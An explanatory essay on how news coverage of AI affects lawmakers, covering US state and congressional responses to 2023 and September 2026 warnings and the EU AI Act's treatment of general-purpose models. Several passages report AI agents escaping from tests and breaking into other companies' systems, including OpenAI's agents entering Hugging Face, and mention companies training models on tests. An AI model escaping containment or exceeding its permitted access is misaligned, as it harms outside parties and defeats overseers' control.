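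*Bottom Up?* used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to study how state and national politicians, the public and the media affect one another's attention across many issues. State legislators responded consistently to debates in Congress, strongly to people in their own states and moderately to regional media. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study, adds that politically engaged partisans had more influence than other constituents. A national news story could therefore reach a state legislature indirectly, after members of Congress start talking about it.

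### What a media storm could show

A media storm is a sudden, large and sustained rise in coverage of one issue across many outlets. It may affect politicians differently from ordinary coverage, because a story that every outlet is running is harder to ignore than the tenth article on a subject. To test this, a researcher could define a storm, for example as a doubling of coverage that lasts two weeks, and then compare how many hearings or speeches follow each extra hundred articles during storms and at quieter times.

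The event that sets off a media storm can also move legislators directly. If an aircraft door blows off in flight, Congress may hold a hearing because of the coverage or because of the accident itself. Researchers try to separate the two effects by comparing similar events that received very different amounts of coverage. This works better for aircraft faults, which are common enough to compare, than for AI warnings, which have had only two large waves of coverage, in spring 2023 and September 2026.

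### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators receive a message. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance research lab at Purdue, ran one in late 2021 with a nonpartisan think tank on AI. They emailed the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300, and randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email.

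Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails gave only basic background about the think tank. Each email also emphasised either economic and geopolitical competition or AI's social and ethical effects. For example, one story was about the rivalry between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

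All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers measured engagement by whether recipients clicked on further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. They had publicly registered their analysis plan before the experiment, which made it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports that stories and expert information worked about equally well, raising engagement by 34% and 28% respectively compared with the control emails.

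In the experiment, legislators responded as much to messages about ethics as to messages about the economy or China, regardless of party. This suggests that politicians do not ignore AI's ethical side, although in the tweets from 2017 to 2019, the public's discussion of ethics did not clearly lead Congress. The offices that engaged most were in well-resourced legislatures and in states with little experience of AI legislation.

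The experiment tested stories that an organisation sent directly to legislators, not news coverage. A newspaper article also reaches a legislator's constituents and rivals, which may put more pressure on the legislator than any email could. But an article may have less effect, because it isn't addressed to the legislator and doesn't come with an invitation. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

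The 34% is also a relative increase. In a hypothetical case where 50 in every 1,000 offices engaged with the control email, 67 would have engaged with a story. A follow-up suggests that interest was limited. When the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators that December to ask them to complete a survey on AI, only 129 offices, or about 2%, took part. The researchers measured clicks and webinar sign-ups, and did not test whether anyone went on to propose or support a bill.

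### How many bills, and what do they do?

State legislatures have been more active on AI than Congress. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills by keyword and identified 3,124 about AI. A language model then sorted the bills by purpose, and people checked the results. Of these bills, 61.7% were regulatory, and about one in four only set up a task force, a study or a report, with no substantive policy. The rest, roughly one in eight, promoted AI.

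The procedural bills show why legislators' attention is a poor measure of action. A legislator who sponsors a task force after a frightening news story has visibly responded to it, but companies can go on as before. Even a regulatory bill is only a proposal until the legislature passes it.

Counts of state AI bills have risen, but different teams used different counting rules. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, cite nearly 150 bills from 2019 to 2022. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, counted 385 in the 2025 sessions, with at least one in every state. The gap is large enough that some growth is very likely, but the counts aren't comparable enough to calculate a growth rate.

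The coverage of 2023 may have moved state legislators to act, but other explanations fit the growth just as well. ChatGPT reached schools, offices and election campaigns in the same period, so legislators could have learned without the news that pupils were using it for homework. The number of bills introduced also varies by state. Denford and colleagues found the most activity in younger, richer and Democratic-leaning states, and the least in older, poorer and Republican-leaning ones. National news reaches all of these states, so it cannot by itself explain the differences, although it might have raised activity everywhere.

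State bills can't yet show the effect of the September 2026 wave. Most state legislatures do the bulk of their work in the first half of the year, so any response will mostly appear in the 2027 sessions.

Counts of bills also don't show whether legislators think AI systems are general or autonomous. To find out, a researcher would need to count words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" in speeches, hearings and bills, and read them in context. Schiff used keyword lists to sort legislators' tweets into innovation, ethics and competition, so a tweet predicting imminent AGI and one about faster tax software could both have fallen under "innovation".

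### After the warnings of 2023

Congress spent a lot of time on AI after the first wave but passed little. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), Sam Altman asked for regulation in 2023, and Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held private "AI Insight Forums" that more than 60 senators attended. The forums produced a framework but no law. In one recent Congress, members introduced over 150 AI bills, none of which became law.

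The open letter and the extinction statement came out in a spring when ChatGPT was also spreading quickly, companies were asking for rules, and executives were coming to Washington in person. The sequence of events therefore can't show that the coverage caused the forums. Heavy coverage, strong interest among senators and an industry request for regulation were together not enough to produce a federal safety law.

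The News International's headline claim also presented something that might happen as something that had, like the "takes over" headline about pharmacists. On 12 September 2026 it wrote that Jacob Coxon's resignation letter had got three senators "onto the same piece of legislation", and it described Ted Cruz as a co-sponsor, but no such bill existed yet. Two and a half weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bill before the election.

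### Before Coxon's post

Some members of Congress were already worried about AI agents before Coxon posted his warning on 8 September 2026. In August, 51 House Democrats signed two letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The letters also called for hearings.

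By early September, little had come of these demands. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found no sign that any committee was preparing a hearing. One congressional staff member told her that the requests had disappeared "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September, and members also had a budget bill, a war with Iran and the midterm elections to deal with. That week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, but Irwin did not expect it to advance.

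She published this on 4 September, four days before Coxon's post, so it is a useful record of where things stood just before the wave. Proposals that already existed by then should not be credited to Coxon.

### What Congress did next

Members of Congress reacted quickly. On 9 September, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel that would deal only with AI.

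One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would save their staff from having to study AI at length. A count of the select committee's supporters would therefore include at least one member who did not believe the warning.

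*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) named the negotiators as Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Since the bill was so close to ready on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, senators were almost certainly discussing it before the post.

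By mid-September the momentum was fading. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed bills from Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley and found no timetable for a vote on any. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. At the end of the month, Cruz said his committee could not consider a bill until after the election.

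Demand for action continued after the talks ended. In October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had published principles for regulating AI. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon was due to testify before New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. The link to the wave is unusually direct here, because the council's speaker had invited Coxon, whose post had started it.

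In early December members of Congress produced two new proposals and a revised one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as serious attempts to regulate the most advanced models. Each would set up a regulator with power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Before 8 September? | What happened by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Yes | Sanders still calling for a ban |
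| Human-operated "kill switch" (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Yes | Lieu promoted it again; no vote |
| Federal testing programme (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Yes | They asked leaders for a vote in September |
| Senate safety bill (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | Probably under discussion | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Yes, with the Republican Jay Obernolte | Trahan revised it, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version |
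| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | No | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, not the researcher) | No | Introduced |

Most of the proposals that members promoted in September predated the wave. The wave gave their sponsors a chance to advertise them, which is an effect on attention. The two new proposals are better evidence of an effect on legislation, because they required new drafting. But they came almost three months after Coxon's post, and much else had happened in the meantime.

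Hearings are no easier to interpret than bills. In the first week of December, members of both parties angrily questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mainly about whether the company's chips had reached China. A database of "AI hearings" would probably include those sessions, although they had nothing to do with agents escaping from tests. The headline of Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) suggests imminent action, but the article describes bills waiting in committee and plans for the next Congress.

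In September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", but his administration acted first. A White House body called the SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for companies developing the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors. Whatever changed the administration's approach, a study that counted only bills and hearings would miss this deadline.

### What else was pushing Congress?

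The most obvious alternative explanation is that legislators acted because of the summer's incidents, not the coverage of them. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in their letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do to computer systems, and House Democrats argued from the same events in their August letters. Members could also follow the story without journalists. Sanders responded on X to Dwarkesh Patel's post about OpenAI's agents, and Luna posted her call for a special session there too.

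*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) helps explain why these incidents may have counted for more than earlier ones. It found that American AI policy had paid very little attention to events that showed social or ethical harm, compared with economic and geopolitical concerns. Agents breaking into other companies' computers raise national security concerns, which Congress was already used to treating as urgent, while a wrongful arrest raises civil rights concerns.

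Still, the incidents alone don't explain the timing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by 4 September the requests for hearings had produced no results. A week later, dozens of members, including some Republicans, were calling for action. That change is the main evidence that Coxon's warning and its coverage had an effect. But the Senate also returned from its recess on 14 September, and members are bound to be more active when they are in Washington.

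Lobbying increased in the same weeks. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards and independent audits, citing the incidents and the whistleblowers. They also asked Congress not to override stronger state laws, which negotiators in the Cruz talks had considered doing. None of the three main bills in December would override those laws, but this doesn't show that the letter persuaded anyone, since Democrats led all three bills and many Democrats already supported state regulation.

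The election took members of Congress away from Washington for six weeks, and Speaker Mike Johnson refused to hold a vote on AI before they left. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that a group of House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed safeguards. But the campaign also gave candidates a reason to talk about AI. Sanders told CNN afterwards that it had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", though this was his impression, and he had been campaigning on the issue himself.

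Party conflict probably best explains why so much attention led to so little law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump had suggested he would not sign new AI rules. Jacobson and colleagues studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022, when the two parties often cooperated. They found that cooperation was easier while AI was new and neither party had a settled position. It became harder as lobbyists organised, AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, and proposals moved from vague agreement to strict rules.

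If that is right, a wave of coverage can persuade more members that they should act, but also push them towards the strict rules that divide the parties. The FRONTIER Act has lost its formal Republican co-sponsor since September, and only one Republican supports the SAFE AI Act.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and several of them said in September that they would deal with AI then if they won. If Congress passes a safety law that year, the new majority will be an obvious explanation, and it will be very hard to tell how much September's coverage contributed.

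## What goes wrong in law when AI's generality is misjudged?

EU legislators had to rewrite much of the AI Act halfway through the legislative process because the first draft assumed that every AI system has one purpose. Lawmakers who overrate AI may buy tools that do not work, or let companies blame their machines. Those who underrate it may have no tests, reporting duties or trained staff in place when AI gains new abilities.

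### One product, one purpose

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. A company selling software to screen job applicants would have strict duties, while the maker of a spam filter would have none. A system's category depended largely on its "intended purpose", which the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) sets in its instructions and advertising.

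The idea of regulating products by their purpose comes from product safety law, where it works well. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain the ground. Manufacturers follow one standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Purpose also matters in consumer law. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall for the competitions it was sold for.

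A chess engine or an X-ray program would fit this scheme, but a language model would not. Suppose a school uses a chatbot to mark exams, which the Commission listed as a high-risk use. The law would require evidence that the system marks accurately and that its training data suit the pupils. But the chatbot's maker did not build it for marking, and the school cannot see the training data. This was already a practical problem in 2021, since OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 ten months before the Commission published its draft.

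Boine and Rolnick partly blame publicity for officials' narrow view of AI. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending, was biased against Black people. COMPAS was mainly a regression, a standard statistical method, with five or six variables. Its maker did not call it AI, but many journalists and policymakers did. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI then used biased reoffending scores as one of its few concrete examples of harm. On their account, people who called a formula "AI" helped persuade officials that AI was a kind of formula, with one job, and dangerous mainly when its data were bad.

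This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Boine and Rolnick counted 2,190 scholarly texts that mention the COMPAS case, not news articles. The Commission also based the Act on the EU's power to harmonise its single market, which would have led its lawyers towards product safety law regardless of news coverage.

### Before ChatGPT and after it

Two bodies amend the Commission's proposals: the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament. All three institutions then negotiate a common text.

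| Date | What happened to general-purpose AI in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposed no rules for it |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council, proposed to exempt it unless somebody gave it a specific purpose |
| May 2022 | France, now in the chair, proposed to cover systems that people might put to high-risk uses |
| November 2022 | Governments agreed on duties but left the Commission to work out the details later |
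| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | Parliament wrote detailed duties for "foundation models" into its version |
| December 2023 | The institutions agreed on duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable |

The table does not support Politico's March 2023 headline *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023), which ran above an article describing rulemakers going "back to the drawing board". The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2021) described a new section on AI with many uses a year before ChatGPT. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) dates France's reversal to 13 May 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, earlier drafts also included the plan to leave details to the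 Commission.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, writes that his employer, the Future of Life Institute, warned the Commission about the gap in August 2021. He has an interest in this account because the institute lobbied for the rules. He also describes Slovenia's text as an early hint that general-purpose AI needed its own treatment, but doesn't mention that the text was an exemption. Still, the Council's documents confirm that the issue was under discussion in 2021.

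The case that news coverage affected the law is stronger after ChatGPT. In November 2022 governments had put off the hard decisions. Seven months later Parliament's version of the AI Act required providers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data, register their models and have independent experts test them. Uuk, who plays down ChatGPT's role, still thinks it made the problem politically impossible to ignore.

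The effect of news coverage is hard to separate from the effect of the product itself, though. Two German members of the European Parliament gave speeches that ChatGPT had drafted, so legislators could learn what it could do without reading about it in a newspaper. Parliament was also the only institution that had not yet settled its position. Its lead negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, complained that governments had kicked "the can down the road", according to MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* (2023), and he might have pushed for firmer rules anyway.

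*ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) reports that Parliament was considering a late addition that would classify AI-written text as high-risk if readers could mistake it for a person's. This looks like a reaction to ChatGPT's novelty, which had astonished people, rather than to its generality. Helberger and Diakopoulos doubted that authenticity was the main problem and pointed to privacy, factual mistakes and over-reliance. The adopted Act leaves such text off the high-risk list and instead requires providers to mark their systems' output as artificial.

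In their essay, Helberger and Diakopoulos objected mainly to the AI Act's structure, and this objection didn't depend on news coverage of ChatGPT. Under the Council's text, a provider could avoid the strict duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Applying the duties only once somebody put a model to a risky use would be too late to fix faults in its data, but applying them to every model that might have such a use would over-regulate. Helberger and Diakopoulos proposed a separate category for general-purpose systems, with regular monitoring for risks to society. The final Act is close to both ideas, though legislators may not have taken them from the essay.

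Publicity did not secure the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, which still depended on a diplomatic compromise a year after ChatGPT became famous. In late 2023, three of the largest member states wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, GZERO Media reported, and companies including Apple, Google and SAP signed a letter in support. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes general-purpose AI as one of the most disputed subjects in the talks, which ended on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

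### What counts as general-purpose?

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into other products. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

The EU AI Act's definition describes generality much as researchers do, by the breadth of tasks, and does not mention minds or people. But it sets no minimum number of tasks. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* equates the definition with what researchers call foundation models, and its examples range from BERT, a 2018 Google language model, to Google's far more capable Gemini.

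The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk to society as a whole from the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Ten days before the deal, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) still put the threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as high. Both figures are round powers of ten, and the change looks more like the result of negotiators seeking an acceptable line than of a discovery about where danger begins.

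The Act also has no category for autonomy. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from a Brussels think tank, argues that agents fit neither the high-risk nor the general-purpose rules, because much of their risk depends on how people deploy them. Legislators revised a law designed for single-task systems just as companies were starting to sell agents.

### How a definition can miss a simple machine

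Other lawmakers and advisers have defined AI by its resemblance to people. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, compared 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019 with the views of AI researchers. Of the definitions in the documents, 57% compared AI systems with human thought or behaviour. Among 86 researchers surveyed, 65% preferred a definition that describes how well a system reasons or reaches a set goal. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

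The policy documents came from companies and campaigners as well as governments, so they are better evidence of what legislators might read than of what legislators enact. The Commission's 2018 definition was one of the technical ones. An earlier survey by the same team is weaker evidence, because only 18 researchers wrote a definition and the two people who sorted the definitions initially agreed on just 56% of them.

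A law that covers only AI resembling human thinking is most likely to miss simple machines. Suppose a city must test any police system that "imitates human thinking". A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars, reads their plates, and checks them against a list of stolen vehicles. One day it reads a B as an 8, and armed officers stop the wrong family. If the reader checks 50,000 cars a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it produces five false alarms a day. Yet nobody tested it, because the police department could reasonably argue that it does not imitate thinking.

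Krafft and colleagues found that city employees did not count licence-plate readers, or software that compares photographs of suspects, as AI. Of 98 researchers surveyed, 80% counted the plate readers and 74% the photo software. The team recommends the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings in pursuit of goals that people set. This definition would cover plate readers, because they recommend whom to stop.

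A broad definition also causes problems because it can cover ordinary software such as spreadsheets, which also make predictions. In 2021 the Council of the EU narrowed the draft AI Act to systems that learn, reason or model, to leave out traditional software. Boine and Rolnick note that some companies wanted a narrow definition to keep their products out, while consumer groups wanted a wide one. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a guide for lawmakers, starts from the premise that no definition is correct for every law. A city that wants to prevent wrongful stops could leave the word "AI" out of its law and require tests of any tool officers use to decide whom to stop.

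### What each mistake costs

Someone who believes the headline "AI is now as good as your pharmacist" may buy the model to check doses, even though it got 12 of 20 dosage calculations wrong. Some judges and probation officers made a similar mistake with COMPAS. A score meant roughly that a certain share of people with similar records would reoffend, but they treated it as a scientific prediction about the individual, giving authority to a program that had no autonomy.

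Overrating machines can also move blame away from their makers. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields objected that this overvalued the abilities of even the most advanced robots, and they partly blamed science fiction and sensational press announcements. A robot has no money, so a victim would depend on whatever fund or insurance the law attached to it, and the manufacturer would have less reason to prevent accidents. The Commission did not take up the idea. It would have put into law the shift of blame that the "Dr. A.I." experiment tested in readers, and such a law could do harm even if the news never described AI in human-like terms.

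The harm from underrating AI's generality takes longer to appear. Asked about ChatGPT in March 2023, the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, told Parliament, "We're not going to regulate this, because it's a specific application." He was wrong about ChatGPT, which was difficult to regulate because it had no specific application. If his view had prevailed, the Commission would have had no staff for general-purpose models when AI agents began to cause trouble.

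The Commission could not yet enforce the corrected law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and those with systemic-risk models must report serious incidents. But the Commission had to wait until 2 August 2026 for the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act might not have covered the agents in any case, because they were taking part in a test and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models not yet on the market.

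By then the Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff, according to Uuk, and could consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Assembling them took about two years. A government that waits for proof that AI is dangerous before hiring anyone will have no inspectors for at least part of the emergency.

### Does talk of AGI crowd out present harms?

Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI distract governments from existing problems and give companies a reason to escape the rules. They point out that California's governor has suggested AI could help solve homelessness. They also think such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. Overclaims can therefore lead to less regulation as well as more. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Denford and colleagues).

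The best argument against dismissing claims of AI's generality as sales talk is that such claims have also led to duties for AI companies, as in Europe. A legislator who dismissed them all would have had no reason to change the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which did not address language models.

*AI Safety* (2024) argues that enthusiasm for AI safety turned the AI Act away from structural harm to people. It cites a December 2023 Parliament press release that promises "safe" AI, but the same sentence of the release also promises respect for fundamental rights and democracy. When Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023, it also expanded the list of high-risk uses to include systems for influencing elections and systems used by the largest social media platforms.

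The better evidence for crowding out came later, when a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Makers of hiring software therefore don't have to meet those duties yet, though makers of general-purpose models already have theirs. But the amendment was part of an effort to simplify EU rules, and a wish to spare businesses explains it at least as well as excitement about AGI.

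If extinction stories were displacing coverage of other harms, they should take up a lot of the news. Two studies from 2025 measured how much they do. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to summarise every harm mentioned and sort it into categories, which left 16,312 articles. An article could fall into several categories.

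| Harm | Share of articles |
| --- | --- |
| Society, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Thinking and feeling, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abuse images | 8.3% |
| Threats to humanity's existence | 7.2% |
| The environment | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of articles, nearly twice as many as existential threats. Newspapers neglected the environment, but they gave far more room to jobs and deception than to extinction. GPT-4o's sorting was rough, scoring 0.60 against people's labels, where 1 would be perfect, though many of its "errors" were defensible alternatives. Such errors can't easily explain a gap as wide as that between 50.6% and 7.2%.

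The same team's other study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries more accurately, with a score of 0.90. It put extinction and unreliable systems in one category, which held about 20% of American articles. Within that category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about weaknesses, such as safeguards that users can easily break, and right-leaning outlets wrote mostly about machines that might wipe out humanity. Risks from how people use AI received the least coverage of any category, at 9.3%, even though they include over-reliance, the harm that the press's own overclaims are most likely to cause.

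These counts weaken the claim that extinction dominated AI news, and they fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines did not make readers less worried about present harms. But they do not measure how prominent the articles were or how legislators spent their time. They also leave out most paywalled sites and end almost two years before the extinction warnings of September 2026.

### Prepare for AGI, or for ordinary technology?

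Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the checklist of eighteen pitfalls, made the most developed case against planning around AGI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Laboratories may improve their models quickly, but hospitals, courts and factories take years to adopt them, because they have to reorganise work and prove that the changes are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect lawmakers to have time to respond. They want governments to strengthen ordinary defences, such as computer security, and to collect better evidence. They warn that drastic limits on who may build AI would concentrate power in a few companies.

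The break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest reply to the argument that slow adoption protects people. Slow adoption does so only if a tool cannot reach people until they choose to adopt it. Hugging Face never decided to use OpenAI's agents on its systems, yet it still had to deal with them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security at both companies, the kind of defence they recommend, would have stopped the attack.

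People who expect AGI within a few years, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, point to how slowly governments work. The European Commission proposed the AI Act five years and three months before it could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If AI systems could match people at most work by 2030, a government that waited for clear evidence before drafting a law would finish too late.

But a law written for one forecast can be as badly wrong as the 2021 draft, which was written for one picture of AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves have found progress slower than in their scenario. If AGI arrives late, governments will have wasted little by making companies test models and report accidents. A ban or strict licensing would do much more harm, and companies that already had a licence would lobby to keep newcomers out.

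Legislators can pass a reporting duty without settling when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence about AI failures, people who expect AGI soon want early warning, and the same reports would serve both. The two sides would still disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a company from training a model.

### Rules that depend less on headlines

At a European Parliament event in March 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned lawmakers against rewriting their rules for each "latest fad", MLex reported. Lawmakers could instead write rules that take effect when a model passes a measured level of ability. For example, a company might have to report a model, and let outsiders check its containment, once it could complete a set of simulated break-ins without help. Neither excited press coverage nor a disappointing launch like GPT-5's would change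 whether that duty applied.

Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, in an analysis published by the Commission's research centre, similarly recommend defining foundation models by their general-purpose capabilities, as measured by standard tests. The AI Act partly does this, since it lets the Commission classify a model by its tested abilities as well as by the computing used to train it.

Computing is the easier of the two to check, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it finishes training, but it is a poor stand-in for ability. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then three years after a model was trained at the threshold, a company could match it with an eighth of the computing and fall outside the presumption. The Council's draft therefore let the Commission update the threshold.

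Tests of ability have different weaknesses. Boine and Rolnick point out that performance depends on the task and setting, that nobody can try every possible input, and that results may soon be out of date because companies keep changing their models. A company could also train its model on the test, or put too little effort into finding out what the model can do. Because abilities are so uneven, a model might fail the simulated break-ins and still be dangerous in a way the testers had not thought of.

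Outside evaluators can catch some of this. In June 2023 Parliament wanted companies to involve independent experts in testing. The compromise that the Council circulated that November required providers to evaluate their models by standard methods, but its list of duties no longer mentioned outside experts. The Commission now has the power to evaluate models itself, but other evaluators may need a company's permission. OpenAI let METR's investigators into its offices, which allowed them to report what the agents that attacked Hugging Face believed about their test. A company with more to hide might have refused. Evaluators also need skills that AI companies pay well for, and those who rely on a company's invitation may hesitate to criticise it.

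The rules also have to change with the technology. The EU left many details to a code of practice, which experts can revise faster than legislators can amend a statute. Nearly a thousand people and organisations helped draft the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. But signing it is voluntary. Meta declined, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both have to prove in other ways that they comply with the rest of the law.

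A law can also require officials to review its definitions, thresholds and lists of risky uses on set dates. This forces them to look again even when AI is out of the news, and gives them a reason not to rewrite the rules in the week of a scandal. MLex objects that officials feel political pressure too, so a power to update the law may only move the reaction to headlines from Parliament to the Commission. Frequent changes would also leave companies unsure what to build.

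A new ability may also appear the month after a review, so the Act lets the panel of 60 experts alert the AI Office to a dangerous model at any time. To protect their independence, the experts cannot have ties to AI companies. But they can warn only about what they know, and the companies usually learn of new abilities first.
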